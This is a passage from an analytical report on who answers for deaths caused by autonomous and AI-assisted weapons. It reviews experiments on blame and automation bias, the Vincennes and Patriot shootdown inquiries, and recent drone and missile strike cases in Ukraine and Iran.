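The way researchers ask about blame also affects what they can find. Kneer and Christen used a separate scale for each party, so a participant could give both the robot and the general a 7. In a court that divides fault, giving one party a larger share means giving the others less. Suppose that jurors who can include the machine assign 40 per cent of the fault for the truck driver's death to the munition, 30 to the commander, 20 to the manufacturer and 10 to the operator. If a judge then tells them to leave the munition out, they have to reassign its 40 per cent, and an army would want to know whether it goes to the commander or the operator. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses this design with mock jurors and generative AI, comparing their allocations before and after removing the machine as an option. The paper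 calls this shift "blame leakage" and connects it to Elish's moral crumple zone. The design is closer than separate scales to what a real tribunal would face, but nobody seems to have tried it with a weapon.

People also separate blame from payment. In earlier research that the same paper cites, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected the developers to pay more. Under American law, the manufacturer in the invented case would probably be immune and so would not have to pay.

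### Whether supervisors really decide

Much of the case for human supervision depends on the assumption that a person watching a machine will catch its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes this less likely. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that the machine is better.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, meaning over-reliance on automated advice, and for distrust of AI. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew more. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrust. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate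 what they understand. It would raise concerns about operators who receive only brief training, but Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge and did not assign it, so other differences between people who know more and less about AI may explain the result.

The best evidence on soldiers so far comes from a repeat of this experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025 the researchers ran it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, out of 529 invited. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant judged ten aircraft from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail, with ten or seven seconds for each. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers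 randomised whether the recommendation was right.

On the easier aircraft, where all the evidence needed for the right answer was visible, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also modelled only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI, knowledge of AI and practice scores, and predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

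It is less clear that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who can recognise the aircraft need less advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public sample also differed from the cadets in being surveyed in 2022, coming from nine countries and including more women. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause.

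The cadets paid attention to evidence, which is more encouraging for weapons testers. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still going on. The public made almost no distinction between the two. If real operators behave like the cadets, telling them how well a munition performed on the range would change how closely they check it, even if the information were false.

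The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but these apparently include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI merely agreed. Keeping a correct answer that the AI has just confirmed isn't algorithm aversion. The number of trials suggests that they were included, because 236 cadets, with five easier aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. Kahn and colleagues do say that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, and the 45 per cent figure is probably best left out of arguments about whether soldiers trust AI too little.

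Other experiments had very different results on how easily a machine can change people's minds. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments framed as drone warfare, with a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants decided whether an ambiguous image contained enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire. They didn't know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and they performed much worse as a result. By contrast, in the Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, participants chose whether to shoot with or without help from an AI that interprets images, and the AI had no significant influence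 either way.

Differences between the scenarios explain much of this. The Australian participants faced simple situations in which they trusted what they saw. At West Point, participants could see the relevant features but had limited time. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately used images that people could not be sure about. People seem to resist a machine when they can check the answer themselves and defer to it when they can't. This is a problem for supervising a munition 20 kilometres away, because its operator gets a blurred image for a few seconds and so is in much the same position as the people who deferred to a robot giving random advice.

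Giving way isn't always a bias, though. Suppose an operator can tell a truck from a radar vehicle on a blurred image 70 per cent of the time, and the manual claims that the munition is right 90 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of vehicle are equally common, the operator's and the munition's errors are independent, and the two disagree, the munition is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

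An operator who believes the manual should therefore defer to the munition when the two disagree. If the munition is really no better than chance, an operator who does this will be wrong in 70 per cent of those disagreements. Whoever put the 90 per cent figure in the manual, or failed to say that it applied only in clear weather, should answer for the resulting deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* similarly argues that if an army instructs its personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault rather than a biased operator.

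An operator can also fail without weighing anything. One operator may never look at the image, while another may see that it plainly shows a crane and still defer to the match score. The first looks like ordinary carelessness, but the second has let the score decide. A disciplinary board might reasonably treat them differently, though a log of what appeared on the screen would be identical in both cases.

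A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with a consistently very accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a munition identify 999 vehicles correctly has little reason to check the thousandth carefully. Improving a munition's accuracy may therefore make operators worse at stopping its mistakes, so an army should not multiply the munition's error rate by the operators' as though the two were independent.

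Machines can also influence judgements that have no right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), robots advised cadets on moral choices in military scenarios. Some cadets changed their position after the advice. When the robot then recommended putting the protection of civilians first, most of those cadets changed again, often back to their first position. They explained their choices by outcomes, duties of protection, personal values and trust in their teammate. A board that read these respectable reasons afterwards might not suspect that the order of the advice had affected the decision. A commander's written reasons for a launch are more informative if the commander writes them before seeing the software's recommendation.

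Salatino and colleagues (2025) studied how AI advice affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that they caused something themselves. Military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without an AI, with an AI that tended to recommend attacking, and with one that tended to recommend restraint. In the morally difficult trials, their decisions shifted toward the AI's advice, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. However, an indirect measure showed that their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials.

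The lower reported responsibility supports Zampaglione and colleagues' worry about a "moral buffer". Even the cautious AI had this effect, which suggests that having an adviser matters as well as what it recommends. But cadets are still responsible even if they feel less so, and the drop matters for accountability mainly if it makes people check the AI's advice less. The mixed results show that an army shouldn't rely on a questionnaire alone to find out whether its operators feel in charge.

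In all these experiments, participants had to act for anything to happen, and they usually gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. The munition's operator, by contrast, sees the machine's answer first, and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. These errors may be the more common kind when one person watches eight munitions. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by making the attack automatic unless the participant presses a button, and comparing how many wrong strikes participants stop with how many they would have ordered.

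The experiments also leave out danger. Cadets who identify aircraft for a small amount of course credit aren't tired or afraid that hesitation will get their friends killed, and it isn't obvious how fatigue and fear would change their decisions. A crew under attack may accept any warning of a missile, as some feared after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, or may start ignoring the system altogether. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) instead examines real incidents, including some in Army and Navy air defence, and recommends changes to training, design and organisational processes. Real incidents involve this stress, but researchers can't rerun one with a different display to see whether the crew would have done better.

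### What soldiers and the public would accept

An army that wants officers to sign for autonomous munitions needs to know whether they would accept that accountability. Surveys of military personnel mostly ask instead whether they trust, support or would serve with such weapons. In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy about how the risks and benefits they saw in autonomous weapons affected their willingness to deploy alongside them. A midshipman might be glad to serve on a ship with an automatic gun that stops missiles, but refuse to be accountable for a munition that searches farmland for targets.

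Kahn and colleagues summarise American surveys by Paul Lushenko and a colleague as finding that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Military and civilian staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence trusted human-operated drones more than autonomous weapons, felt less anxious about them, and thought their use showed more respect for human dignity. These samples can't represent armed forces in general. Cadets have never commanded anyone in war, and officers who dislike a weapon may still use it when ordered to.

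One of Lushenko's surveys was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge several imagined systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. This would be a good way to ask officers about responsibility. Each officer could read several versions of the search for radar vehicles, with different error rates, different amounts of civilian traffic, and a video link in some versions but not others. For each version, they would say whether they would sign the launch order knowing that a board would question them about any wrongful death. If most would sign for a search over desert but not over farmland, the army would learn where its officers think the evidence is too weak to justify a launch. Signing a hypothetical order has no consequences for the officer, so an army would get better data from real refusals, and the reasons for them, if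 it gave operators a protected right to refuse.

Surveys of the public mostly measure support for autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, tested three worries: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody will be responsible for bad outcomes (the "responsibility gap"), and that killing by machine is undignified. People's attitudes depended most on whether they thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. Philosophers have given the responsibility gap much more attention than voters seem to, though respondents who worry about errors may be thinking partly of who would be held responsible for them.

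Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways across the four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China. If voters care about such errors, governments have an incentive to advertise their weapons' accuracy, and most voters will have no way to learn how it was tested.

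## Investigations of air defence errors in 1988 and 2003

In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. People supervised the weapons in all three shootdowns. Unlike volunteers in an experiment, the crews believed that an attack was seconds away. Official investigators later reconstructed what the crews saw and did.

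### What Aegis displayed and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The scheduled flight to Dubai was running 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew of the Vincennes, who thought the Airbus was an F-14 fighter, hit it with two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

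The ship's Aegis system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked aircraft and helped guide missiles. It could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to judge that themselves. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and specialists extracted the data from the ship's tapes. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the tapes with the crew's testimony.

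| | On the tapes | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III only, which any aircraft can send | Also Mode II with code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three miles from its centre | Not on the centreline, where airliners usually flew |

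The Mode II signal probably came from a different aircraft. A sailor had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the zone from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the airliner. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The sailor who made it had a screen that would have shown the airliner climbing. Fogarty thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The captain's adviser on air warfare could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him but passed the report on. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he had reacted to people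 he knew to be reliable.

This is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that if the captain, Will Rogers, had relied only on the computers, he might not have fired. But the ship's equipment made the mistake easier to miss. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used showed the aircraft's position and an "F-14" label typed by a crew member, but could not show its altitude.

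Some people had doubts. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. Two sailors on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recalled identifying the contact as an airliner. The frigate's captain decided that it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft.

Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He had permission to attack at 20 nautical miles, but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. According to a less redacted copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report, he turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Fourteen seconds later, the sailor supervising the missiles pressed the button that authorised firing, and the first missile launched three seconds after that. The button press was the last recorded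 human decision before launch, but the sailor was following Rogers's order, so it makes sense that the inquiry focused on Rogers.

### Good records with important gaps

The tapes recorded even the buttons that crew members pressed without effect, and investigators could hardly have learned this much about the confusion from interviews alone. The missile supervisor asked the system more than 20 times to assign a radar to guide the missiles, while the ship's anti-air coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for the post, failed to complete the authorisation.

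But Aegis did not save what people did at the captain's and the adviser's consoles, and the ship's list of recorded circuits doesn't include the internal one on which the sailor called out a falling altitude. The investigators knew where the airliner was at every moment, but had to rely on people's memories to work out when Rogers was told it was descending. Those memories were unreliable. Several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty found that one of them was remembering the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

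The tapes also showed that the government's first public account was wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the aircraft was diving, flying at a warplane's speed and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted him on each point. Without the tapes, Crowe's account would have been hard to disprove, because several sailors sincerely remembered much the same thing.

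However, the redacted copy released to the public leaves out the finding that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight with the gunboats. That finding was relevant to any claim by Iran.

### Who answered for the airliner

Fogarty recommended that the Navy not discipline anyone. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the identification zone follow the selected aircraft. He also recommended research on stress in combat, and missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones would imitate airliners. Crowe added that engineers should redesign the displays to help crews make rapid decisions.

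General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed that Rogers had acted correctly on the information he had, but thought the adviser should have checked it. He sent the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe objected that the adviser's mistakes were not culpable. He also objected that such a letter was supposed to be private and leave an officer's career unaffected, which was impossible after so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named the adviser as Lustig, so he received some public blame anyway. Nobody was prosecuted, and in 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service as the ship's captain.

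Crist and Crowe had the same evidence but disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was approaching the ship without answering warnings. If Crowe was right, the adviser deserves less blame and the Navy more, because Rogers might have destroyed the airliner even with accurate information. The fault would then lie largely in how the Navy had taught its captains to treat unknown aircraft.

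Crist found that the regional task force had directed ships to label "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and ordered a correction. Fogarty also found that the ships' radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Someone senior to the crew had approved both practices, but neither Fogarty nor his reviewers recommended action against anyone for them. Fogarty worked for Crist, whose command was responsible for operations in the Gulf, so he was investigating his own organisation.

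Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that Fogarty blamed the sailors and not Aegis. That contrast is too simple, because he also recommended changes to the equipment, and a system that records altitude accurately can still display it poorly.

The consequences for the United States as a state came slowly. President Reagan expressed deep regret but did not formally apologise. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Some relatives had also sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, but an American appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because they arose from combat. The families therefore received this money through their government, which is broadly what one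 would expect under the general rules on state responsibility.

### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, computers and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them and fired. They had hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both airmen died.

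The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory causes. Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles worldwide rather than on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent.

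The software also took into account whether an object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted the missing code as another contributory cause, though the code would have helped little if the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power.

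The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were working largely on their own. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

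The crew's decision to launch is the last human decision the board describes. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which the board criticised for not preventing such a mistake.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It described the operating method as "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war the crews were fighting. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Crews who had learned to trust the system would have little reason to expect this.

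The task force also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended repairing the IFF, giving crews a better picture of the surrounding airspace and letting operators control more of what Patriot did. The Tornado case shows why operators would need these changes together. The crew could already hold fire, but they had almost no way to check the symbol on their screen.

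### The second Patriot shootdown

On 2 April, 11 days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The military's published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft or which procedures the soldiers broke. It also did not show who made the last human decision, how long the soldiers had, or whether the operating mode mattered. The Defense Science Board, which had briefings from several investigations, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

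A Central Command spokeswoman said the military had decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The report had taken more than 20 months to be released. White's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks that he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want them punished.

The lack of punishment is easier to understand in the Tornado case than in the F/A-18 case. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, soldiers had broken procedures. There may have been good reasons not to discipline them, but the public summary did not give any.

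Neither shootdown led to a known prosecution, and the published findings do not mention compensation. A British defence minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the Tornado's loss (Caplin, 2004). That was accurate, but several people had made decisions that contributed to the loss, including approving the broad missile criteria and sending the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived. The published British summary does not identify who made those two decisions.

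### Causes without culprits

Horowitz and Scharre think that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see has meaningful control, despite depending entirely on sensors and computers. By that standard, neither Rogers nor the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado lost control just by relying on machines. Both made conscious decisions, but Rogers received false information although his ship held the correct data, and the Patriot crew had little information beyond what the system told them.

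The investigators traced the errors to design, training and procedure, most clearly in the Tornado case. But they treated these causes as problems to fix, and did not ask which officials should answer for them. They judged each person by the information that person had been given. Rogers relied on his adviser, who relied on a sailor under extreme stress. This is fair to each person, but it can clear everyone in turn, and it leaves out the people who chose the displays or the training.

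Rogers, his adviser, another of his officers and the admiral who had approved the attack all had to explain themselves as formal parties to Fogarty's inquiry. The inquiry provided one part of accountability, the questioning, but its reviewers decided against even the mildest formal consequence. That decision may have been right for the adviser, and it may have encouraged other sailors to speak honestly in later inquiries. No one was similarly questioned about who had let a known IFF fault persist for years, which is harder to defend.

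Later changes did not end such errors. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a US Navy F/A-18F, as The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reported. The Navy released its findings almost a year later, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

### Why these cases say less about weapons that search alone

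The Vincennes and Patriot crews each had a particular object on a screen, and someone could have refused to attack it. In the hypothetical search for radar vehicles, the commander approved the attack before the munition had found anything. If the munition had no video link, nobody could have suggested that the truck might be civilian, as one officer on the Vincennes did about the airliner. The Defense Science Board's remedy of giving operators more control would also be impossible without a link.

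The investigators were lenient largely because the crews had very little time and believed they were about to be attacked. The planner who chose the 25 square kilometres was probably in no such danger and could have spent an hour checking for crane trucks. A board of inquiry that followed the reasoning of 1988 and 2003 should therefore be stricter with that planner than Fogarty was with Rogers.

Like the past failures in Chateigner's check, these cases cannot show how often supervisors prevent a wrongful attack, because a crew that correctly ignores a false alarm is rarely investigated.

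The evidence was also unusually easy to preserve, and the victims had influential backing. The Vincennes survived with its tapes, whereas a munition is destroyed when it detonates. Iran could sue in an international court, Britain could hold its own inquiry with American help, and the F/A-18's pilot belonged to the same armed forces as the soldiers who shot him down. The family of a truck driver killed by an autonomous weapon might have no recording and no government able to press their claim.

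## Investigations of AI-guided and AI-assisted strikes since 2024

Outsiders have had much less evidence in three recent cases than Rear Admiral Fogarty, who had the Vincennes's tapes and could question the ship's crew. The cases are a Ukrainian test of drones that chose their own targets, a Russian drone that killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The drones in the first two cases may have been autonomous weapons. People approved the target in Minab, but they had software to help them find and rank targets, and critics suspected it had contributed to the mistake.

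The table shows what was public by early December 2026.

| | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Minab, 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | A drone-maker says the test took place | Three civilians died, and similar drones had a computer but no antennas | An American missile hit a school, and the target data were years out of date |
| Alleged or inferred | The drones killed two soldiers | Software was choosing the final target | Overreliance on AI contributed |
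| Last human decision | Launch | Launch, after programming the destination | Approval and launch of the missile |
| Who holds the main evidence | The company and perhaps Ukraine's armed forces | Ukraine has the wreckage, and Russia any mission records | The Pentagon |
| Has anyone answered for it? | No known inquiry | No named suspect | No published findings or reported discipline |

### The test near Bakhmut

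New Scientist published the claim that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line in what he called "Terminator Mode". dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* says they chose targets within a given radius. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024.

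Nobody watched the drones attack. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says that they had no video feed or other connection, and that "Everything it sees will be killed." People later flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to a summary by AI Directory. The team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

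That conclusion may be right, but artillery, mines and piloted drones also kill soldiers on that front. To rule them out, an investigator would want video of the area from just before the launch and fragments from the bodies that matched the drones' explosives, neither of which the reports mention. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in portraying his products as deadly, but the story is awkward for his government. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and describes the mission as a one-off test.

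It isn't clear whether that rule already applied in 2024. In July 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The rule may exempt tests, or it may have been relaxed.

The last human decision was to launch. The planner in the invented case restricted the munition to radar vehicles, but these drones were apparently confined only to an area and could attack anything within it. Whoever approved the flight therefore had to be sure that the only people there would be enemy soldiers who were still fighting. A wounded man crawling away from a trench is no longer a lawful target, and Kokhanovskyy's description doesn't suggest that the drones could recognise such a man.

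Ukraine could investigate this by examining the launch order, the software and the video from the later flights. Nobody seems to have opened an inquiry, perhaps because the only reported victims were enemy soldiers, whom an army may usually kill lawfully. Inquiries into wrongful deaths are a poor way to control such tests because they begin only if the drones kill the wrong person and somebody finds out. The official who approved the test should have to explain that decision even if the drones hit only lawful targets or nothing at all.

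### How investigators inferred autonomy in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and experts told The New York Times why they thought the drone had guided itself. Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both summarise the newspaper's article.

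The Ukrainian experts believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks would choose the final target. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching a tank.

Investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of others that Russia had launched at the city, some of which had failed to detonate and were largely intact. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Radio silence alone would be weak evidence that the drones had no operator, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, but it needs an antenna to receive them.

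An operator can also steer a drone through an optical fibre that unwinds behind it, which requires no antenna and produces no radio signal. The fibre needs a spool, which experts examining intact drones would probably notice, but neither summary mentions one.

The drones also contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is meant for robots and computer vision. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs, so the identification doesn't depend on Ukraine's account. But a drone may need such a computer just to navigate. The computer held images of the terrain, which the software could compare with the camera's view to stay on course. A drone that did only this would be steering itself to a place that people had chosen, as some cruise missiles do.

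The code is therefore the most important evidence. The Russians hadn't encrypted the module, so the experts could read it, and they said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone that can recognise propane tanks but can't contact an operator has to act on a match without human approval.

This evidence is still only weakly linked to the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but the wreckage of the lethal one does not appear in the newspaper's article. Outsiders must therefore rely partly on the officials' account of it and partly on its resemblance to the others. The resemblance is some evidence, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. But an army testing drones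 may load different software on different ones to see which does better.

Ukraine is also a party to the war, and anyone who can read an unencrypted module may be able to alter it. Ukraine could address doubts about tampering by letting outside experts copy several modules and compare them. If the modules are complete, the experts could also run the recognition software on photographs of the petrol station to see what it selects. They could then try it on water tanks, tanker lorries and parked buses and count its mistakes, which is the kind of test its Russian makers should have run. The summaries don't report that anyone has tried this.

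### What the wreckage can't reveal about the people

A recovered drone holds some evidence of human decisions. Its terrain images could show the planned route, and the categories in its code show what the software was trained to attack, but neither identifies the people who made those decisions. They also can't show why the operators chose this station, whether they knew that customers were there, or who let them test an experimental system over a city. Any records of these things are in Russia.

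Investigators may not be able to reconstruct the last few seconds from the wreckage either. Unless the module saved its images and match scores and survived the explosion, nobody can tell whether the software had selected a tank before the drone reached the building. If it hadn't selected one, target selection did not affect where the drone exploded, and the immediate cause was bad steering.

The drone may not even have been an autonomous weapon under the UN Group's definition, which excludes attacks on particular objects that planners have already picked. It may fall outside the definition if the operators picked this station and the software decided only which part to hit, but it falls within it if the software could attack any propane tank it came across. The code might show which was the case, but the published descriptions of it don't.

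Either way, the case is a poor example of a responsibility gap. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It can become a lawful target, for instance if an army refuels its vehicles there, but neither summary reports that this one had. If the drone had worked as the Ukrainian experts think its operators intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at the station. The operators therefore have more to explain than the engineers whose software failed to steer the drone around a building, though a court would still need evidence of what the operators intended and knew.

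The people who launched the drone had no link to it, so they could not change anything after launch. Ukrainian prosecutors can investigate, and the ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes committed in Ukraine, although Russia isn't a member and is unlikely to hand over suspects or records. Neither Meduza nor The Insider names a Russian unit or commander.

Nvidia, by contrast, answered questions. It denied selling the modules in Russia and said that they were widely available from resellers and that it couldn't track each one. Examiners can sometimes learn more from a module's markings. Ukraine's military intelligence found the same kind of module in a new Russian cruise missile, and the module's markings showed that it dated from March 2025, when Western export restrictions were already in force. Investigators might use such markings to trace a distributor who broke the restrictions, but they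 can't use them to identify the officer who chose the petrol station.

### Old target data in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Other counts are lower, including one of at least 123 children. President Trump tried to deny American responsibility, but by 11 March two American officials had described preliminary findings that the United States had carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

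The missile was a Tomahawk, which is not an autonomous weapon because people set its target. According to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times and relayed by Futurism, officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

The data were wrong because the building had become a school. The DIA's label dated from when it stood inside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating the building from the base by 2016, so the label was about a decade or more out of date. The school had its own website, and Just Security reports that the building had been painted in bright colours and playgrounds had been added.

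The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike. But the targeting staff missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems weren't properly connected.

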